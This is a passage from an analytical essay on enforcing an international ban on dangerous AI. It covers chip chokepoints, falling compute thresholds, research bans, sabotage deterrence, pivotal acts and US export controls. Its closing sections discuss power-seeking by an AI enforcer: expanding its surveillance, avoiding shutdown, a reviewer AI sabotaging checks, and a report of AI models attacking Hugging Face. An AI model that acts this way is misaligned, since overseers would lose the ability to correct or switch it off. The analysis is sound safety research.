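Earlier releases had gaps in the same range, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Companies may have had equally good private models sooner, so the true gap could be longer. Epoch AI, using a different measure, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a somewhat longer gap in skill at cyberattacks and cyberdefence.

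If a ban took effect now, everyone would already have models about three months behind the best public ones, and no enforcer could recall the copies. The ban's remaining effect would depend on how much those models improve with further training. The draft treaty allows up to 10²³ FLOP for such training, which 16 H100s could perform in about ten weeks at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume.

Some evidence suggests that training after pretraining can make a model much more capable. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, against 137 for GPT-4.5, which had done better in pretraining. Kaplan attributes these differences to reinforcement learning. A violator may therefore not need a new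 pretrained model, but reinforcement learning can also take a lot of compute, so the scores don't show that a violator with 16 chips could match these gains.

### From one gate to many

As the threshold falls, the enforcer has to look for smaller and less distinctive sites:

| Chips needed | What the site looks like | When, at sixfold a year | When, at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A 10-megawatt building with a row of cooling towers | Now | Now |
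| 1,000 | A building with the cooling of a hospital or supermarket | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 | A shipping container with air-conditioning units | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 16 | A university laboratory's cluster | 3.6 years | 5.9 years |

By the time 100 chips are enough to break the prohibition, the number of data centres that could hide a violator may have risen from about 1,325 to about 30,000. If the enforcer has to guess which site to raid, the share of plans that work falls by a factor of about 23, so the task needs 4.5 more bits of optimization.

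A violator who scatters the chips makes enforcement harder still, because the same ban then requires pursuit instead of control of a chokepoint. After two years of sixfold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, 280 chips are enough, and the violator could put 14 in each of 20 rooms, keeping every room below the registration threshold. If each room is as hard to find as each of the 20 evaders in the earlier example was to stop, closing at least 18 rooms takes 12.3 bits, compared with 3 for the chip factory. Closing at least 15 takes 5.6 bits, but could leave the violator with five rooms running at a quarter of the original speed.

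The enforcer could instead keep its methods simple and lower the threshold as efficiency improves. It would then have to register and inspect universities, small businesses and eventually the owners of home computers. Its optimization would stay weak, but it would inspect many more people, most of whom have no plan to build anything dangerous.

Chatham House proposes backing up the controls on chips with limits on training compute, controls on what users can ask of AI models, and checks on who rents powerful systems through the cloud. A violator would have to get past all of these. But a violator who runs downloaded models on privately owned chips avoids both the cloud checks and the controls on users, so the extra layers work best against those who have to rent.

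Kryś and colleagues still think export controls matter. Distributed training needs chips as much as ordinary training does, so a country that can't buy chips gains little from knowing how to scatter them, while a violator with plenty of chips gains much more.

### Whether a halt would last long enough

The threshold calculation uses rates from a period when companies were spending heavily on AI research. A halt would take away much of the compute they use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

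(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a halt cut research compute to a tenth and left labour unchanged, algorithmic progress would slow to about 35% of its earlier speed. A sixfold yearly gain would become 1.9-fold, and the fall from 10,000 chips to 16 would take about 10 years instead of 3.6. If research compute fell to a hundredth, the same fall would take about 29 years.

These figures apply the model far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it, and they assume that research labour stays constant. AI systems now do a growing share of research. If they multiplied research labour by ten, progress would be about 26% faster than before the halt, even with a tenth of the compute. These systems also need chips to run, which gives the enforcer some control over them. But a halt that limits only training, and still lets people run AI researchers, might not slow efficiency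 gains much. The draft treaty therefore also restricts some research, although research is much harder to police than chips.

Whether the chokepoint lasts long enough depends on what people need the time for. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour a worldwide halt until researchers can justify confidence that it is safe to continue, which they think could take decades. A chokepoint that fails in 3.6 years would not last long enough for that unless the halt also slowed research a great deal. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard caps on compute, enforced partly through security features in the chips, and argues that they are feasible because so few companies make the chips. Developing controls that a capable government couldn't remove might take two to five years. A temporary chokepoint could cover much of that time, though the new controls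 would not restrict old chips.

Governments can gain time by setting the initial registration threshold far below the number of chips a dangerous system needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the amount of compute under monitoring must either grow as efficiency improves or be large from the beginning. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, each additional year of protection requires a starting threshold six times lower. If a dangerous system initially needs 10,000 chips, violators could build one below a 16-chip threshold after 3.6 years, and below a 1,000-chip threshold after 1.3 years.

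That margin shrinks if dangerous systems already need less compute than the designers believed. backslashN describes a proposal, Plan A, to publish advances in algorithms on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter in the same discussion argued from Kaplan's figures that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so the pause could not last as long. Publishing the advances would also give violators each improvement immediately, without their having to steal or discover it.

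## Which parts of enforcement still need strong optimization

Controls on chips do little about a violator who already has enough of them, a researcher who finds a way to need fewer, or a government that refuses to take part. A lasting ban on dangerous AI has to deal with all three, as well as with factories and data centres. A weakly optimizing enforcer could do some of that work, but how much depends on the task.

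### Six enforcement tasks

The tasks differ mainly in whether one plan works against every violator and keeps working after violators have studied it.

| Task | Optimization needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing supply | Low | A few suppliers can apply one rule to every buyer |
| Counting and registering chips | Low | Inspectors compare a physical count with a list |
| Routine inspection of known sites | Low for counting chips and measuring power, higher for judging software | Operators can disguise what their chips are computing |
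| Finding small secret projects | High | Each project hides in its own way and learns from the ones that inspectors catch |
| Policing research | Low with a list of approved methods, high without one | New ideas don't resemble old ones, and many need few chips to test |
| Compelling a state that refuses | Very high | The opponent is about as capable as the enforcer, and a bad plan could start a war |

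Nobody has measured what share of ordinary plans would succeed at these tasks, so the placements are judgements based on how each task works. The easy tasks provide much, but not all, of what a treaty needs. According to MIRI's summary of ways to verify an AI agreement, governments would want to know where the chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do. Counting chips mostly establishes where they are, and power readings help show how people use them. But Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody can yet put an upper limit on what a model can do.

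Some tasks, such as tracing CFC-11, require great skill but not strong optimization. So even the hard tasks include some work that people could safely give to a mild AI, such as spotting data centres in satellite images.

### Small secret projects

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project, a known AI company that mostly obeys the law, and a rogue academic or small group. The hardest problem is a data centre that inspectors don't know about, because its owner could use it to test new ideas and to run AI systems that do research.

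MIRI's governance team does not expect inspectors to find every chip. One member guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden after a treaty took effect, and that the number would fall as chips broke. At the speeds the draft treaty assumes, 10,000 H100s in one place would take about four months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's limit, and 500,000 would take two and a half days. The upper end of the guess is reassuring only if the hidden chips belong to many owners who can't combine them.

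Paying whistleblowers avoids much of the difficulty of searching for these projects. The enforcer makes the same offer to everyone and relies on an insider who already knows the project's location to come forward. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

Whistleblowing works best against projects with many staff. Suppose each person on a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 200 staff has an 87% chance of exposure each year, but one with 20 has an 18% chance. AI systems that take over research will shrink these teams. Scher points out that once AI can do most of the research, a secret project needs chips but hardly any experts.

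The more active methods on Scher's list include spying, interviews with researchers, and sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters or chip buyers to catch people willing to break the law. A sting succeeds only if the target believes the story, so each target needs a different plan. Training an AI to do this well would mean rewarding it for deceiving people, which is a bad habit for an enforcer to learn.

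Human investigators can do this part. A mild AI could sort tips, compare them with sales and electricity records, and suggest which to follow up, while a judge decides whether to allow a search. Scher proposes international warrants, possibly with a judge the host country has agreed to. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows challenge inspections, but no member has ever requested one.

The ban can also tolerate some secret projects if they are too small to succeed. A drug cartel, for instance, has money and smuggling experience, but it would have to obtain thousands of chips and recruit some of the few people who know how to train advanced models. It would become a serious threat only if the number of chips it needs fell far enough, which depends mostly on research.

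### Research that needs few chips

The draft treaty's ban on some AI research is hard to enforce because many new methods take few chips to develop. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and about two thirds took fewer than 16, the treaty's threshold for registration. Scher describes clusters of eight as "effectively undetectable".

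Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at a larger scale, where inspectors can see them. That makes large monitored clusters a chokepoint for research as well as training. The draft treaty requires runs above 10²² FLOP to use approved methods, and inspectors or a program can compare a run's code with the list of approved methods. Someone who discovered a better method in secret could not try it on a monitored cluster without revealing it.

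A list of approved methods keeps optimization low because the enforcer can refuse anything unfamiliar without working out whether it is dangerous. But it also blocks harmless research that uses a new method until somebody adds that method to the list. Without a list, the enforcer has to recognize dangerous ideas that nobody has had before, perhaps in code that a clever researcher has disguised.

AI could read far more code than human inspectors can, and it could keep a company's secrets private by reporting only whether it had found a breach. But Scher warns that the reviewing AI must have the relevant skills, resist users who try to trick it, and not be trying to sabotage the checks. An AI that understood new methods well enough to recognize them under any disguise could probably also invent new methods, so the enforcer would have the ability the ban is meant to keep out of use. A reviewer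 that only compares code with a list needs much less understanding.

Much of the effect of a research ban would come from ordinary law. Article IX of the draft treaty would have each country set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes forbidden work, and gives people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. These are routine jobs for a regulator. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people do research that matters to the most advanced AI, few enough that an agency could know who most of them are.

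Scher guesses informally that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If it cut both labour and computing power to 10%, algorithmic progress would also slow to 10% of its earlier speed by Tadepalli's formula. A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would become 1.2-fold, and the fall from 10,000 chips to 16 would take about 36 years instead of 3.6. Scher calls the guess speculative, but by this calculation a research ban could prolong the life of the chokepoint more than any improvement in inspection.

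AI systems that can do AI research could undermine this result. Governments can monitor AI systems more closely than they could ethically monitor people, but anyone can copy a model, and a small one can run on a home computer. Scher suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. It is late to do this, because AI systems already do a growing share of the leading companies' research, and downloadable models are only months behind. Allowing monitored chips to run only approved models would still help, but it wouldn't affect hidden chips.

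Even a ban that took little optimization to enforce could do harm. Scher warns that governments could misuse the enforcement tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Full-time auditors in a few AI companies would be much less intrusive than software that monitors the work of every researcher.

### Countries that stay outside an agreement

A country outside the treaty could welcome the researchers and projects that treaty members have banned. MIRI's main answer is for members to refuse to sell such countries AI chips or the machines for making them. Members would also forbid their own citizens to fund or assist banned research anywhere. Countries that joined would gain access to supervised computing centres, and poorer ones would get help with the costs.

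This is chokepoint control on a larger scale, and it should work against most countries. If the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all took part, it would be many years before any outsider could make leading AI chips. The same measures would do little against a country that already had millions of chips or its own factories. MIRI's plan therefore depends on persuading the United States and China to join early.

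If a country outside the treaty moved toward superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could end by disabling the hardware. A member that left would have to spend its last 12 months in the treaty helping to neutralize its own clusters, and would face the same pressure if it then pursued superintelligence. Similar pressure did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

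A government might also refuse inspections for reasons that have little to do with cheating. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could be spies. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

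Better analysis might not have closed that gap. Daley argues that AI would help inspectors detect violations, but would also help them infer secrets unrelated to the agreement. AI also cannot "manufacture a mutual interest in restraint". A government that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to warn its rivals.

Changing such a government's mind is close to the worst possible task for a mild optimizer. Few ordinary plans would succeed, and some could lead to war, so even a small increase in the probability of choosing one of those matters.

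### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed. Expecting this, each state should decide not to try. The sabotage could range from covert interference to open attack, and the early steps would give the targeted state a chance to back down.

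MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests this plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line, and its rivals must be able to monitor that line and explain clearly where it is. The rivals must also be able and willing to carry out their threat. The threat must outweigh what the state could gain, and the state's leaders must respond to incentives.

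The red line is the plan's biggest weakness. Hendrycks has suggested placing it where thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* objects that companies approach that point gradually, so rivals may be unable to say when they have crossed it. Once they reach it, there might also be too little time to respond. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* also argues that the plan lacks the clear line that makes nuclear deterrence work.

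Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and a government can repair or replace much of its equipment. *Refining MAIM* gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges and probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games the paper's author had seen, the United States and China slowed each other's projects but never stopped them.

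A delay may not be enough to change a government's decision. Suppose the government values winning the race at 100 and its project costs 10. With a 50% chance of success, the project is worth 40 on average after costs. If the threat of sabotage lowers the chance to 20%, the project is still worth 10, and the government should stop only if the chance falls below 10%. Fear that a rival will win gives it even more reason to continue. An enforcer that wants to deter the government by sabotage alone therefore needs very strong optimization, because it must be able to make failure almost certain against an opponent that repairs each weakness it finds.

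A rival also has to judge how advanced a project is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are poor guides to this. American officials were surprised in January 2025 when DeepSeek released a model that had needed much less equipment than they expected. They could also make the opposite mistake and attack a cloud-computing project because it had bought a lot of chips.

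Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that states will spy on each other's AI projects and consider sabotage whether or not anybody plans for it, so agreeing on the steps in advance is safer. They add that a vague red line can still work, as when American generals hint at a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. Most forecasts also suggest that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

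Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, observed that a state loses about as much by giving up its program as by having rivals sabotage it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would slow a rival, but a weaker argument that it would stop one.

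The reply about vague red lines is more persuasive for human governments than for an AI enforcer. Diplomats can explain what they meant and notice misunderstandings, but a mild enforcer needs a rule it can apply without much judgement. *Refining MAIM* suggests moving the red line back to advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which rivals can see much more easily. Deterrence would then help protect a chokepoint. An AI could help monitor the line, and people would decide what to do if a state crossed it.

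Governments might have to make that decision sooner than the theorists expected. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that a former national security official has called on the United States to start preparing for military strikes on Chinese data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms will probably make deterrence temporary.

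RAND researchers have suggested less confrontational ways to keep the peace. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, so that countries would be less afraid of coming second in the race. If that worked, governments would have less need to compel anyone, though a resilient country might also feel freer to keep building.

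### The claim that no pivotal weak act exists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has a more general argument against relying on a weak AI. It appears in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay that MIRI also publishes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Yudkowsky expects that a few years after one group can build an AGI capable of destroying the world, several others will be able to do so as well. Somebody therefore has to perform a *pivotal act*, which stops everyone else from building one. A pivotal *weak* act would meet three conditions:

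- The AI that performs it is so weak that it would be safe even if its designers had made mistakes.
- The act is powerful enough to stop all other dangerous AI projects.
- People can't do it without the AI.

Yudkowsky argues that nothing meets all three conditions. Stopping every project takes a lot of power, because many of the people running these projects don't want to stop and are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them. If people can't do it themselves, they need an AI that finds plans they could not have found, and such an AI is dangerous. A weak AI may well be safe, but it would not prevent others from building AGI.

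The essay's example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors that most AI developers use. Yudkowsky doesn't recommend this, and offers it only as a slight overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take. It is an extreme pursuit task, because tiny machines would have to find every GPU on Earth without harming anything else. If an ordinary plan had an independent 90% chance of disabling each of the 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, disabling them all would take about 200 bits of optimization, compared with three for the earlier example of controlling a chip factory.

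Controlling a chokepoint could plausibly meet the first two conditions, at least for some years. An AI that checks chips against a register can be very weak, and nobody can train the largest models without enough chips. But controlling a chokepoint fails the third condition, because people can check a register too. It is therefore not a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim, but the claim doesn't rule out using a weak AI to do enforcement work that people could do and haven't done.

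A job might remain undone because nobody knows how to do it, or because the governments that could do it have not agreed to. Only the first problem calls for an AI that is better than people at finding plans. Dutch officials already know how to license a lithography machine, and inspectors know how to count chips. Governments mostly lack a political agreement to apply these methods to everyone, including the companies and armed forces of the countries that control the supply.

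An AI that could persuade or force unwilling governments to sign the agreement would be a very strong optimizer, so a weakly optimizing enforcer can only come after they have agreed. Yudkowsky warns that restraint by the major powers only delays disaster unless progress in hardware and software stops everywhere. On that view, guarding a chokepoint is pivotal only if people use the extra time to make AI safe or to build controls that last longer.

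### Many governments instead of one enforcer

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) agrees that no pivotal weak act exists, but concludes that if one institution can't safely change the world's course by itself, many institutions should each do a part. Critch calls this a *pivotal process*.

Critch objects that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone performs it. A laboratory that planned to destroy everybody else's chips would frighten its rivals into racing to act first. It would also have to hire people willing to break into other companies and violate national borders, and its managers could hardly trust those people not to do the same to the laboratory. A process that many states carry out in stages gives others less cause for alarm and leaves more time to correct mistakes.

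Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in response who would operate the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. On this view, a vague plan can seem gentler than a pivotal act only because it leaves out the force it would require.

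Chokepoint control addresses much of this better than Critch's example does. The Netherlands can license lithography machines, Taiwan can check who orders advanced chips, and South Korea can track memory, all using ordinary legal powers within their own borders. As long as dangerous training needs a large cluster, nobody has to monitor every computer. But Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse still applies to any country with its own chips and factories.

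MIRI now favours an agreement of this kind. According to MIRI's essay on deterrence, Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international ban on advanced AI development and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Two years later, Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty, which relies on human inspectors and national governments. This fits the argument in *AGI Ruin* that people have to do the job themselves if no safe AI can do it for them.

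Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will. They expect that governments would accept intrusive inspections, and pay for better ones, if leaders came to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. That is plausible, but leaders might be convinced too late. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI's governance team examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to.

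### What an AI enforcer would add

If governments did agree, they would not strictly need an AI to guard the chokepoints. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Two inspectors at each of the 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts would be 2,650 people, which is well within the means of a few large countries. Covering all 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts would take 60,000 inspectors.

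An AI's ability to work without rest would therefore be most valuable as the threshold falls and the number of sites grows. It could check every serial number and power reading day and night, whereas people would have to check a sample. It could also raise an alarm within seconds, before a large site could finish a forbidden run. Governments would have to agree on the first response in advance, because a month of discussion after the alarm would waste that speed.

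Impartiality would be harder to achieve. Neither China nor the United States would trust the other's inspectors with its companies' secrets. Both might accept a machine that looked at everything and reported only breaches. But each would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with it, and nobody can yet inspect a large neural network well enough to rule that out. Their experts could, however, check every line of a short program that compares two lists.

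An AI could also make a government's threat to cut off another country's chips more credible. The government may back down under pressure from the companies that sell them. If an AI automatically stopped shipments whenever the count was wrong, and both governments had to agree to restart them, lobbying one government would not be enough to restart them. Most mistakes would only delay some deliveries.

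Giving a machine the power to carry out sabotage or military threats would be far more dangerous than letting it stop shipments. Suppose it assessed one rival every week, and each assessment had a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly concluding that the rival had crossed the red line. Over ten years, the chance of at least one unjustified attack would be about 41%. This could be true even of a machine that optimized very weakly and followed its rule exactly, because the danger would come from the force it could use. Governments that want a weak enforcer should therefore let it stop shipments and leave any use of force to people.

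## Whether the mandate can stay narrow

An enforcer that is only allowed to stop shipments today might have a much larger job in five years. The enforcer could expand its own job if more power would help it enforce the ban. The people in charge could also expand it if violators found a way around the original rules. Good design can weaken the enforcer's incentive to seek a larger job, but it can't prevent a government from giving it one.

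### Why almost any goal can favour gaining power

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, explains the problem with an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. An AI whose only goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet into computers, because more computing power makes a proof more likely. It has no wish to hurt anyone, but people are using resources that it could use for the proof. It also prepares for attempts to switch it off, since being switched off would stop it from finishing the proof. *Instrumental convergence* is the hypothesis that most goals lead to such behaviour, because power and resources help with nearly all of them.

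An enforcer's goal would give it a reason to expand its surveillance, since more would always help a little. It would also give it a reason to avoid being switched off, since smuggling would probably rise afterward.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, shows that making an agent mild, so that it doesn't insist on the best plan, is not enough to make it behave better. In the paper's main example, the video game character Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple. If his goal gives these three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible goals. A maximizer takes the outcome worth 10. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. A quantilizer that draws from the best two thirds of three equally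 likely outcomes does the same.

| Value the goal puts on death | Number of goals | Maximizer survives | Satisficer or quantilizer survives | Random choice survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Average | | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The milder agents respond less sharply to the goal, but on average they survive exactly as often as the maximizer, because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to stay alive and shuffling the values treats every outcome alike. The paper proves a general result for *retargetable* methods of choosing, roughly those that a change of goal can redirect from one outcome to another. If the outcomes that require power contain *n* copies of the outcomes that don't, then at least *n* times as many versions of a goal favour the first set as favour the second.

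Real choices can be far more lopsided than Pac-Man's. Suppose an enforcer ends up switched off in one possible outcome and still running in 999 others, all equally likely in the base distribution. If the enforcer is a quantilizer that draws from the best eighth, it will end up switched off once in 1,000 times, averaged over all the ways of shuffling its goal.

The paper's result for quantilizers depends on that assumption of equal likelihood. A weak enforcer would draw from plans that officials might propose, and those are far from equally likely. If officials would hardly ever resist an order to shut down, the enforcer will rarely do so either. But officials ask for more staff and authority much more often. If a fifth of their plans include such a request, and those plans score best, every plan in the top eighth will include one.

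The theorems also count goals without showing which ones training produces, so they can't give the probability that a particular enforcer will seek power. The paper lists some cases in which its results are no cause for concern, such as an agent that nobody can retarget, or one whose immediate actions are all that a new goal can change. A short program that approves a shipment when the serial numbers match a licence is safe for the second reason, because changing the list of licences changes which shipments it approves but can't make it plan to avoid being replaced.

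Lack of ability gives some protection too. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learning algorithm called DQN could not get out of the first room under any of the rewards the paper considers. Better algorithms explore more of the game, so they can learn to pursue goals in other rooms. The paper argued in 2022 that AI agents seemed safe partly because they could not yet learn the long series of actions needed to gain power. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had much more of that ability. An enforcer that stays within its mandate may do so only because it is unable to expand it, and an upgrade could change that.

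### Giving the enforcer tasks that end

An agent has less reason to gain power if more power would not help it. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that carries out a series of orders, each limited in space, time and effort. Once the AI has carried out an order, further effort must not count as doing it better. The AI can ask its users questions before and during the work, and it needs only as much power as the order requires.

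A ban has to be enforced indefinitely, but people can divide the work into tasks that end. They might tell the AI to compare March's shipments with the licences, deliver a report by April 5 and stop. Buying more computers in May or preventing people from switching it off on April 6 would not improve the March report. The instructions also have to limit effort, because even a satisficer with a modest goal might build a maximizer to achieve it.

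Dividing the work into short tasks leaves long-term planning to the people who give the orders. Arbital warns that this creates a moral hazard for as long as the AI runs, because its users have a powerful and obedient tool. An AI with fixed long-term goals would tempt its makers mainly while they were building it. Short tasks therefore give the AI less reason to expand its role, but they make it easier for people to expand it.

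The limits are also hard to build. *Task-directed AGI* suggests that choosing a task-based AI over an autonomous one might reduce the safety problem only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It has in mind an AI that could perform a pivotal act, which is far more than an enforcer needs in order to check serial numbers. But Arbital's *Limited AGI* gives two reasons why even modest limits can fail:

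- Greater ability helps with all sorts of small steps within a task, so designers would have to remove the incentive to gain it in many separate places.
- A general AI doesn't have a separate module for each subject. Designers can't simply make it good at reading shipping records and bad at planning burglaries, because both may depend on the same general reasoning.

*Limited AGI* recommends not running a dangerous search at all, rather than running it and trying to ensure a safe answer. For an enforcer, that means leaving out any component that generates plans for gaining access or influence.

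Mateusz, in *Bounded AI might be viable*, is more optimistic about separating useful abilities from dangerous ones. AlphaFold, an AI system for biology, has removed obstacles to research, and it won't cause an existential catastrophe on its own. Separation is harder when the abilities a job requires are themselves dangerous. Catching smugglers may be such a job, unlike counting chips, because an AI that understands how to deceive an inspector could do so itself. Mateusz also points out that a model can gain abilities when people connect it to other software. Testing the enforcer on its own is therefore not enough, and somebody has to test it again each time a government connects it to a new database or gives it a new power.

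### How the chip controls grew

People and circumstances can widen a mandate even if the enforcer has no ambitions at all. American chip controls are a good example, because human officials ran them and published the rules. The policy began as "small yard, high fence", which meant protecting a few technologies very strictly and leaving other trade alone. It then changed repeatedly:

- **October 2022:** The first rules restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips, run supercomputers and make advanced semiconductors, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.
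- **October 2023:** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those restrictions.
- **December 2024:** BIS added high-bandwidth memory, more chipmaking equipment and certain foreign-made products.
- **January 2025:** The AI Diffusion Rule set up worldwide licensing for chips and some model weights. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for chip factories and packaging companies to carry out.
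- **May 2025:** BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- **November 2025:** BIS (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of certain listed companies.
- **January 2026:** BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse to license certain chips for China.
- **November 2026:** BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule, but introduced new controls on five more countries and on data centres anywhere that serve Chinese companies.

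The Diffusion Rule went furthest. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes its three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies could buy chips freely, and countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, could buy none. Each country in between could import chips equivalent to about 50,000 H100s in total through 2027, with higher limits for companies that met strict security conditions. Large American companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. By the time of the rule, the export rules had grown by most of a thousand pages in 30 months.

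CSIS calls the limits on chips in each country an admission that the government could not police every buyer. The limits left fewer chips for smugglers to divert, and officials didn't have to identify the smugglers. Such a limit, like a falling registration threshold, keeps enforcement simple but applies to many more people.

The rule never took effect in practice. The government dropped it amid protests from industry and allied countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is encouraging because it shows that people can undo an expansion. But even the loosening of January 2026 created new work. According to the Federal Register, exporters could send China at most half as many of a given chip as they shipped to American customers, and buyers had to screen their own users to prevent unauthorized remote access.

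In October 2023, BIS wrote that Chinese companies might undermine the controls by renting computing power over the internet. The government took three years to close most of this gap. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the unaccounted-for Nvidia chips, is suspected of selling such remote access.

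Under the November 2026 rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count together, and that the rule still applies if a data centre changes its customers after buying the chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, except for most sales to American companies. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting one other senior official. BIS says it will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls, so a rule about chips is now also a reason to pressure governments.

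BIS, the enforcing agency, announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule behind this expansion and directed its release (BIS, 2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. An AI enforcer with no interest in power would not have prevented this expansion, because the new task came from above the enforcing agency.

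### Whether a narrow aim needs broad powers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the expansion of the chip controls was built into the original policy. If a government restricts a valuable physical product, people will smuggle it, and the government will then add rules to stop the smuggling. Keeping a few chips from China turned out to require rules for data centres, chips and advanced models in every country. Ball thinks the controls had worked reasonably well and may have been wise, but that they also gave China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain.

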